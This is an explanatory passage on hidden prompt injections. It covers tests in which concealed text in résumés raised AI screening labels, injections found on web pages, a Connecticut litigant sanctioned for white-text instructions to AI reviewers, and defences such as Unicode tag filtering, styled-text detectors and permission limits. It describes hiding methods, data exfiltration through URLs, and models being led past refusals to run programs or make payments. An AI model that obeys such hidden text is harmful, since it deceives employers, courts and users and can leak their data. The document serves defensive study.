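Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, tested a different kind of decision. They used real LinkedIn profiles and job adverts and had models label each candidate as not a match, a potential match or a strong match. An attack succeeded if the added text raised the label. The tests covered 150 pairs of jobs and candidates and four kinds of text:

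- an instruction saying that the candidate was a strong match;
- keywords taken from the job advert;
- an invented job that matched the advert;
- a false notice that the employer had relaxed the requirements.

The researchers left the instruction in plain text. They put most of the other material in HTML that would hide it on a web page, using white text, zero-size type, comments and elements marked as not displayed. The table shows success rates for some of the models, averaged over four positions in the profile.

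| Model | Instruction | Keywords | Invented job | Relaxed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6% | 82.4% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 93.7% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.6% | 6.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 13.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 50.8% |

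Hidden keywords, the most common kind of hidden text in the hireEZ résumés, were the least effective for most models. Their success rate ranged from 6.6% to 22.5% across all models except the two GPT-5 models with minimal reasoning. Some of those successes may be chance, since a model can label the same résumé differently on a second reading. The experiment didn't include the ordinary keyword matching that many employers' software performs, so hidden keywords may still help applicants there.

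The false notice worked best on most models. But it was also much longer than the plain instruction, and parts of it were explicit instructions to treat every candidate as a strong match. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of changing the job requirements from the effect of repeating an instruction many times.

These tests used HTML, so they are a poor guide to white text in a PDF. The test text included styling code, which extracted PDF text normally lacks, and labels that openly described the skills or experience as hidden. Such labels could lead a careful model to discount the text. In Khodayari and colleagues' tests, models also followed injections less often in HTML than in plain text, so real hidden text might work better than these figures suggest.

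An instruction's effect also depends on the kind of decision the model is making. With GPT-4o-mini, an instruction moved a candidate up a ranking of equal candidates in 60% of Baxi and colleagues' trials, but raised a candidate's label in only 12.6% of Mu and colleagues' tests. The studies used different wording, but their tasks also required different amounts of persuasion. A slight preference can decide the order of ten nearly identical résumés without being enough to get an unsuitable candidate labelled suitable.

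However, unsuitable candidates did sometimes benefit. Mu and colleagues asked three people with hiring experience to label 61 pairs, and all three rejected the same 19. The models gave a favourable label to 5.3% of these candidates without added text and to an average of 42.2% with it, across all models and attacks.

An applicant's chances may depend at least as much on the employer's choice of model as on a hidden prompt. Models disagreed widely even on 463 unaltered pairs. A small DeepSeek model rated 80.3% of the candidates at least a potential match, compared with only 19.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The human reviewers agreed on which of three labels to use for just 20 of 61 pairs.

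### Instructions on web pages

Nobody has a figure for web pages as simple as the one in 100 for résumés. Google looked for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of the HTML and extracted text of billions of web pages. According to SecurityWeek, the company searched for known patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives.

False positives were the main difficulty. Many matches came from research papers, blog posts and security articles that quoted prompt injections to explain them, so a simple count of suspicious phrases would partly measure how much people write about the subject. The study left out social media, where Google had seen injections and planned a separate investigation.

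The remaining cases included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, attempts to raise a site's search ranking, and helpful guidance for AI systems. Some were malicious. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's description of pages with commands to delete all the files on a user's computer. Google thought its example was unlikely to succeed. Most of what it found looked like the work of individual site owners who were experimenting or joking, without the more advanced methods in recent research.

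Google reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This relative increase could mean a rise from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200, so it can't show how likely an agent is to encounter such a page. A search for known patterns will also miss new wording, and it can find more cases simply because people copy a familiar prompt. The increase may include visible prompts as well as hidden ones, since a search of extracted text can match both.

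The security companies Forcepoint and Zscaler have examined particular attacks on the web. Forcepoint has published payloads, and Zscaler has described two campaigns and reported that 4 of the 26 models tested (15%) made a fraudulent payment. This percentage does not measure the chance that an attack will take someone's money, because it depends on which models the testers chose, and an agent can pay only if its user has given it access to an account.

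Both companies sell security products and gain customers when people take these threats seriously. This gives them a reason to publicise the most alarming cases, though it doesn't make their findings false. Google's incentives are more mixed, because it sells security services but also wants people to trust its own AI products. Finding a payload proves that someone published it, and a successful test proves that a model can follow it. To estimate the harm, researchers would also need to know how many real agents visited the pages and what they did there.

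### A court filing in Connecticut

In October 2025, a plaintiff representing himself sued a healthcare company in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* quotes the court's finding that a motion filed on 24 July 2026 contained tiny white text instructing any AI model that reviewed the document to agree with the filing and help reverse a clerk's decision against him. The hidden prompt had no effect, but a Connecticut judge had to decide that summer what to do about it.

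404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that the text was in three-point type and that its journalists found it in the files on the court system's website. The court discovered it without special software, when someone reading the documents noticed that two of them had more white space than the plaintiff's other filings.

The court ordered the plaintiff to explain himself and warned him about concealing text. He then hid more text, including a greeting in which he hoped nobody could see it and a link to a SpongeBob SquarePants video. These later messages were jokes and contained no instructions to an AI system.

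He said he had been auditing the court. Some of his motions had come back with only the word "denied", and he wanted to know whether anyone had read them. He told 404 Media that the hidden text would reveal any use of AI by the court and would otherwise have no effect.

The Waseda professor made a similar argument about peer review, and it has the same weakness here, because the hidden text asked for a result in the plaintiff's favour. Berman (2026) reports in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* that Judge Walter Spader Jr. did not find the explanation credible. Spader pointed out that the plaintiff could have addressed any AI system in visible words, which the other side could have answered, and he treated the concealment as evidence of bad intent.

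The Connecticut courts do not use AI to review filings. According to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*, Judge Spader had denied the motion after reading a printed copy. He still ruled on 6 August that the attempted prompt injection deserved a penalty. He compared it to a private message to a judge, which is improper because the opposing party can't see it and respond.

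No existing rule covered the case. Connecticut had recently adopted a rule on AI in court documents, but it was meant to stop people from submitting unreliable AI output, such as invented cases. Spader relied instead on the duty to be honest with the court and on the court's general power to protect its proceedings.

Spader found no American decision directly on point, but cited one from Brazil, where a regional labour court had penalised lawyers in May 2026 for using white text to try to manipulate its AI docketing tool. Unlike the Connecticut court, the Brazilian court had an AI system that the text could reach. Spader considered this difference unimportant because the Connecticut text was aimed at any tool a reader might use, which could include software used by the defendant's lawyers.

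404 Media gave ChatGPT the motion and asked it to decide the case, and it ruled against the plaintiff. When the journalists then asked whether the document contained a prompt injection, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it. The ruling is mild evidence, from a single test, that ChatGPT resisted the injection. Its later explanation is weaker evidence, because it mentioned the injection only after a question that suggested the answer.

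Berman quotes Spader's claim that the tactic "is now everywhere". Neither the two court cases nor the hireEZ figures support so broad a claim, although courts will rarely find hidden text unless they look for it.

The case could continue, but Spader withdrew the plaintiff's permission to file electronically, so the plaintiff has to submit documents on paper. Printing removes pure white text because the printer uses no ink for it. The plaintiff objected that light grey text could survive if the court later scanned the paper, which is true if the scanner and text-recognition software can pick up letters that a clerk overlooks.

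## Finding and removing hidden instructions

The Connecticut judge made the plaintiff file on paper, which removes any text that doesn't show up in print. Software can also remove hidden text, but the method depends on how someone hid it. Invisible characters have known code points, so a program can delete them. Text hidden by styling uses ordinary letters, so a program has to work out whether a person could read it. Words in an image are stored as pixels, so a program has to find them before it can remove them.

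### Filtering by code point

A few lines of code can filter out tag characters by dropping every code point from U+E0000 to U+E007F. Cisco published a Python version, along with a detection rule for YARA, a tool that searches files for byte patterns. The rule triggers on more than ten sequences that begin with the bytes F3 A0. The flag of England contains six tag characters, so two of these flags are enough to trigger it. Some phishing emails scatter only a few tag characters through their words and could stay below the threshold. The same two bytes begin 240 of the 256 variation selectors, so the rule also catches most text hidden in those.

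The filter has to run on the final text, just before tokenization. Some websites store invisible characters as escape codes, which a filter will miss if it runs before other software decodes them. Text also reaches a model by many routes besides the chat box. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes tests on Antigravity, a programming environment that Google released in late 2025. Johann Rehberger hid instructions in a source code file and in a ticket from Linear, a project-tracking service, which the agent fetched with a tool. A filter on the user's typed messages would have missed both.

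Skills, the instruction files that coding agents load when a task calls for them, can also carry hidden instructions. According to Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, OpenAI's Codex can load them from a folder inside the project. Someone who contributes files to a shared project may therefore be able to supply instructions as well as code. Rehberger recommends scanning for tag characters automatically whenever a team builds or tests its software, because human reviewers can't see them.

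Graves considers a filter in the tokenizer the most robust option, since the model then never receives the hidden characters. But only the company or person running the model can install one.

#### Repeated checks in Java

AWS warns that a commonly recommended filter can fail in Java. Java stores text in 16-bit units, which are too small to hold a tag character, so it stores each tag character as two units called surrogates. U+E0001, for example, becomes DB40 followed by DC01. If an attacker puts one such pair inside another, Java reads only the inner pair as a tag character. The filter deletes that pair, and the two outer surrogates then join to form a new tag character.

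In Java, deleting a hidden character can join the two halves of another one on either side of it, so AWS advises developers to repeat the filter until the text stops changing. Its Java sample also deletes unpaired halves, partly because some models can reassemble adjacent ones. That leaves nothing to recombine, so the repetition is mainly a safety margin. Python treats each character as a single unit, so deleting one can't join its neighbours, and one pass is enough.

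Developers should test these samples before relying on them. The Java sample checks only the last 16 bits of each code point for unpaired surrogates, so it would also delete some rare Chinese characters, including those from U+2D800 to U+2DFFF. AWS also suggests settings for Guardrails, its service that blocks unwanted prompts instead of cleaning them. One group of settings gives five surrogate pairs as examples of tag characters, but all five encode variation selectors. AWS tells customers to check the settings for false alarms.

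#### What blanket removal breaks

Deleting every tag character turns the flag emojis for England, Scotland and Wales into plain black flags. AWS thinks few businesses will mind. A more selective filter could keep tag characters that follow a black flag and spell one of the three valid codes, and remove all the others.

Deleting every zero-width character does more harm. Graves points to the zero-width joiner, U+200D, which affects how neighbouring letters combine in Indic scripts such as Devanagari, used for Hindi. It also joins several emoji into one. A family emoji can combine a man, a woman and a child, who appear as three separate people if the joiners are removed. Removing the zero-width non-joiner similarly damages Persian spelling.

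Graves therefore recommends looking for the patterns that the encodings produce. His zero-width version of the 12-character instruction "Reply VIOLET" is a run of 96 invisible characters, which serves no purpose in ordinary writing. An attacker could break up the run by spreading the characters among visible letters. A filter that counted invisible characters across the whole document would catch this, but it might also flag long Persian texts.

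Variation selectors need their own filtering rule, because a filter for the tag block doesn't remove them. FireTail used undeclared variation selectors to hide text behind an emoji. Software could keep selectors in combinations that the Unicode Consortium lists and delete the rest.

Graves also suggests watching for models that write programs to decode invisible text, since access to Python raised compliance so much in his tests. But these programs use commands that are also common in harmless code, such as the one that returns a character's number. The check would also miss a model that can read tag characters without a program.

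### Two detectors for styled text

A filter can't delete white text by code point, because a white A and a black A are the same character. To search the hireEZ résumés, Zhang and colleagues built two detectors that examine how the page looks. Both are now part of the company's products.

The first, the Hybrid Cascade Detector, begins with four tests on each piece of text in the PDF. It flags text that meets any of these conditions:

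- the type is smaller than about 4 points;
- the distance between the text colour and the background colour is less than 15;
- the brightness of the pixels in the area varies by less than 3.0, measured as a standard deviation;
- less than 1.5% of the pixels in the area differ from the background.

The three-point type in the Connecticut filing would fail the first test. The last two tests use the page as drawn, so they can detect transparent or unpainted text even if its stored colour is black.

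The colour test treats red, green and blue as three directions in space and measures the straight line between two colours:

distance = √(red difference² + green difference² + blue difference²)

The detector flags near-white text coloured (250, 250, 250), which differs from white by 5 in each colour channel, a distance of √75, or about 8.7. It doesn't flag text coloured (240, 240, 240), which differs by 15 in each channel, a distance of √675, or about 26. That text still gives off only about 13% less light than the white page and is easy to miss.

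The brightness test may not catch the second colour either. If the letters cover a tenth of the area, the standard deviation is 15 × √(0.1 × 0.9), or 4.5, above the limit of 3.0. With the near-white text, it can't exceed 2.5 however much of the area the letters cover. A higher colour threshold would catch more faint text but also flag more of the pale grey that designers use for decoration.

If any of the four tests flags an excerpt, the detector sends it to a language model, GPT-5 in this study, which judges whether the applicant meant to manipulate the screening. Only about 2% of résumés reach this stage. The stage is needed because converted documents often contain stray fragments that nobody hid on purpose. However, it also exposes the model to the hidden text, which could include an instruction to call the excerpt harmless.

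The second detector, the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer, turns each page into an image and extracts the text from the same PDF. It then uses a vision-language model to identify which extracted words are missing from the images and assess whether the difference looks deliberate. Because it has no fixed thresholds, it can catch a method of hiding that nobody has written a rule for. But the model is used in place of a human reader, and models can sometimes read letters that people overlook. If the model reads the (240, 240, 240) text in the image, it may report that nothing is hidden.

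#### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases it finds. Zhang and colleagues compared the detectors on 62,029 résumés and checked a sample from each group by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule-based detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
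| Page comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Applying those rates to each whole group gives a precision of 86.1% for the rule-based detector, with about 110 false alarms, and 92.7% for the page comparison, with 44. The rule-based detector's false alarms were mostly decorative text, remains of watermarks, and unusual headers and footers. In the page comparison, the vision-language model wrongly marked plainly visible words as missing from the page.

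Recall is much less certain. The two detectors together found about 724 real cases, of which the rule-based detector caught 94% and the page comparison 77%. Those figures exclude any cases that both missed. Based on the hand check, there could be up to roughly 1,800 of these, which would put the rule-based detector's recall at about 27%.

The page comparison is also slower and more expensive, averaging 24.8 seconds and 1.34 cents per résumé, compared with 1.35 seconds and a hundredth of a cent for the rules. Only 62,029 of the 83,277 résumés got a valid result from both detectors, mainly because the page comparison ran out of time. Zhang and colleagues say this happened chiefly with very long résumés, and suggest comparing one page at a time. An employer could also run the rules on every résumé and use the page comparison to check the ones they flag, since every sampled case that both had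 flagged was real. That would reduce false alarms but also discard the real cases that only the rules had caught.

#### General detectors

Zhang and colleagues also tested three general detectors for prompt injection on 100 résumés with hidden text and 9,900 without. PromptGuard is a classifier trained on a large collection of attacks. PromptArmor asks a reasoning model whether a text contains an injection. DataSentinel uses a model trained to be sensitive to injected instructions. The researchers report precision and recall, which readers can use to estimate the number of false alarms.

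| Detector | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 58.3% | 7% | About 5 |
| PromptGuard | 45.5% | 5% | About 6 |
| DataSentinel | 0.9% | 87% | More than 9,000 |

DataSentinel flagged nearly everything, so its high recall is not useful here. The other two tools may have low recall because they are reasonably good at finding instructions but unsuited to finding hidden lists of skills. Most applicants had hidden keywords rather than instructions. If the 100 test cases were typical, only about nine or ten contained an instruction, and PromptArmor's seven correct alarms could include most of them.

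The test can't rank the hireEZ detectors against the general ones either, because the researchers chose its 100 positive cases from résumés that both hireEZ detectors had already flagged. It does support their main argument. A hidden list of programming languages reads exactly like a visible one, so a detector that receives only the extracted text can't tell them apart.

### Checking images

Nagaraja and colleagues suggest running text recognition on each image and passing any words it finds to a filter before the model answers. The recognition software must read faint letters at least as well as the model it protects. It must also process the same version of the image that the model receives, because the words in a resizing attack appear only after the image has shrunk. The filter can't reject every image that contains words, since people upload receipts, signs and screenshots for the model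 to read.

They also suggest replacing the image with a written description suited to the user's question, so that the main model never receives the pixels. However, the model that writes the description still receives them, and might follow the attacker's instruction or copy it into the description. The user also loses any detail that the description leaves out. Nagaraja and colleagues present these measures as directions for defence and give no success rates.

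The researchers' own attack worked less often as the letters became fainter, so even modest cleaning, such as a slight blur, might make the least visible text unreadable to the model. The same cleaning could also make the small print on a real receipt harder to read.

To prevent resizing attacks, Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. Users would then have to shrink large images themselves and could see the result before uploading it. The researchers advise against searching for the safest resizing method, because the attack isn't limited to the three methods their tool supports.

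They say a product that has to change an image should always show the user the version the model receives, including in command-line programs and programming interfaces. A preview helps much less with near-white letters, which are as hard to see there as in the original. It also helps only if somebody looks at it, and many agents process images with no one present.

### After the hiding place is gone

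Even if filters for invisible characters, checks on styled text and image scanners all worked perfectly, attackers could still write instructions in plain sight, as many did in the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues. Cisco points out that attackers can also disguise instructions in encodings such as base64, which looks like a meaningless string of letters and digits. A filter for tag characters would not remove these.

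Detecting hidden content is still worthwhile because it gives human reviewers back the chance to notice something wrong. It also catches hidden keywords and false statements, which a model trained only to reject instructions might accept. But if an agent can send email or run programs, its developer has to assume that some injections will get through.

#### Permissions and confirmation

By default, Antigravity let the model judge whether a command was safe to run on the user's computer without asking permission. Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to download and run a program from the internet, but Rehberger found ways to make both do it. Embrace The Red concludes that a model's refusal can't serve as a security boundary. A rule enforced by a separate program can serve as one because no wording in a document changes it.

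The environment also had no confirmation step for tools connected through MCP. Rehberger's hidden text in the Linear ticket could therefore give an attacker complete control of the developer's machine. He recommends that users switch off dangerous tools, turn off automatic execution, and list the few commands they would trust the model to run on its own. He withheld the details of the attacks. Google published a list of known problems and said it was working on fixes.

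An agent that asked for permission before every action would be tedious to use, and people who have to approve dozens of routine requests may stop reading them. One compromise is to let tools that only read information run freely and require approval for those that change something or contact the outside world. Rehberger warns that reading can also leak data. In one of his demonstrations, Antigravity used one tool to read a file of secret keys and another to open a web page whose address contained the keys. Neither tool changed anything, but the attacker received the keys. Embrace The Red therefore advised Amp's developers to make their agent ask the user before visiting any untrusted site.

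Trail of Bits calls such restrictions the strongest defence, and says that text in an image should never start a sensitive action without the user's explicit approval. The approval request has to show exactly what will happen. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, for example, shows a developer the result of an MCP tool and lets the developer decide whether to pass it to the model. This helps with visible injections, but a result containing tag characters would look harmless unless the display marked them.

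In Saxton's home system, a separate program blocks the system's actions once it has read a web page, so the protection doesn't rely on anyone's attention. This also prevents some reasonable tasks, such as reading a page and emailing a summary of it. For people who use Google's coding agent Jules, Embrace The Red suggests a cruder limit: keeping private code and passwords away from the agent altogether, so that an injection can't steal them.

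#### Training and other safeguards

Developers also train models to ignore instructions in outside content. They publish some of the results in system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and risks that accompany its release. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 4.8 across its safety tests for agents. The largest gains were in resistance to prompt injection when the model wrote code, operated a computer or used a browser. Anthropic also reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios.

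Anthropic's extra safeguards lowered the attack success rate within 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1% when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, according to VentureBeat's report on the model's February 2026 system card.

Anthropic's safeguards worked better in a browser. In late 2025, Anthropic tested four models against an automated attacker that adapted its attacks and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table shows the share of all attacks that succeeded.

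| Model | Model alone | With older safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards cut the attack success rate by at least 80% for every model. That reduction was larger than the difference between the weakest and strongest models without safeguards, so in this test the improved safeguards mattered more than the choice of model. The older safeguards had barely helped Opus 4.5.

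These browser figures can't be compared with the 57.1% for Opus 4.6, because they are success rates per attack and the 57.1% is the rate within 200 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports both kinds of rate for one set of strong attacks from Gray Swan. A single attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, but the rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100.

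All these numbers come from a company testing or publicising its own products, and none is reported separately for hidden and visible prompts. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

### Who should do the filtering

Software can easily delete tag characters, but people disagree about whether the model provider, the application developer or the user should do it.

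Rehberger puts much of the responsibility on the model provider. He argues that every product built on Gemini, including Google's own Jules and Antigravity, inherited the problem because Google left it in its models and API. A filter at the provider would protect all of them. Graves prefers filtering in the tokenizer, which would also be the provider's job, since application developers can't alter a commercial model's tokenizer. Rehberger still tells developers to strip invisible characters themselves, as Sourcegraph did in Amp.

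AWS leaves the task to the application. It provides access to models through its Bedrock service, but its advice consists of code customers can run before sending text to a model and settings they can switch on. One argument for this arrangement is that the developer knows what the text is for. A program that analyses suspicious emails may need the invisible characters that should never reach a customer service chatbot, and it would break if the provider silently deleted them.

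Google dismissed FireTail's report as a matter of social engineering. According to TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue*, this position makes the end user responsible, though the account comes from Viktor Markopoulos, who made the report. Users may distrust a strange summary, but they are badly placed to take on this responsibility because they can't inspect characters that their screen doesn't display. Google has also been inconsistent, since it accepted Rehberger's report about the same behaviour as a valid bug in 2024.

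Providers have good reason to remove tag characters by default, because these characters have almost no ordinary use outside three flag emoji. The few developers who need them could ask for an exception. OpenAI's filter seems to have removed them without causing obvious problems. But this filter covers only one encoding, and GPT-5.2 still followed instructions hidden in zero-width characters in many of Graves's tests. A provider can't delete every zero-width character without damaging Persian and Hindi text, and the right rule depends on the languages an application handles.

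The provider has even less evidence of white text or tiny type when an application extracts the words from a PDF and sends only those, because the colour and size are lost. Only the application can then compare the page with its text. If users upload the PDF directly to a chatbot, the provider extracts the text, so only the provider can check for hidden words.
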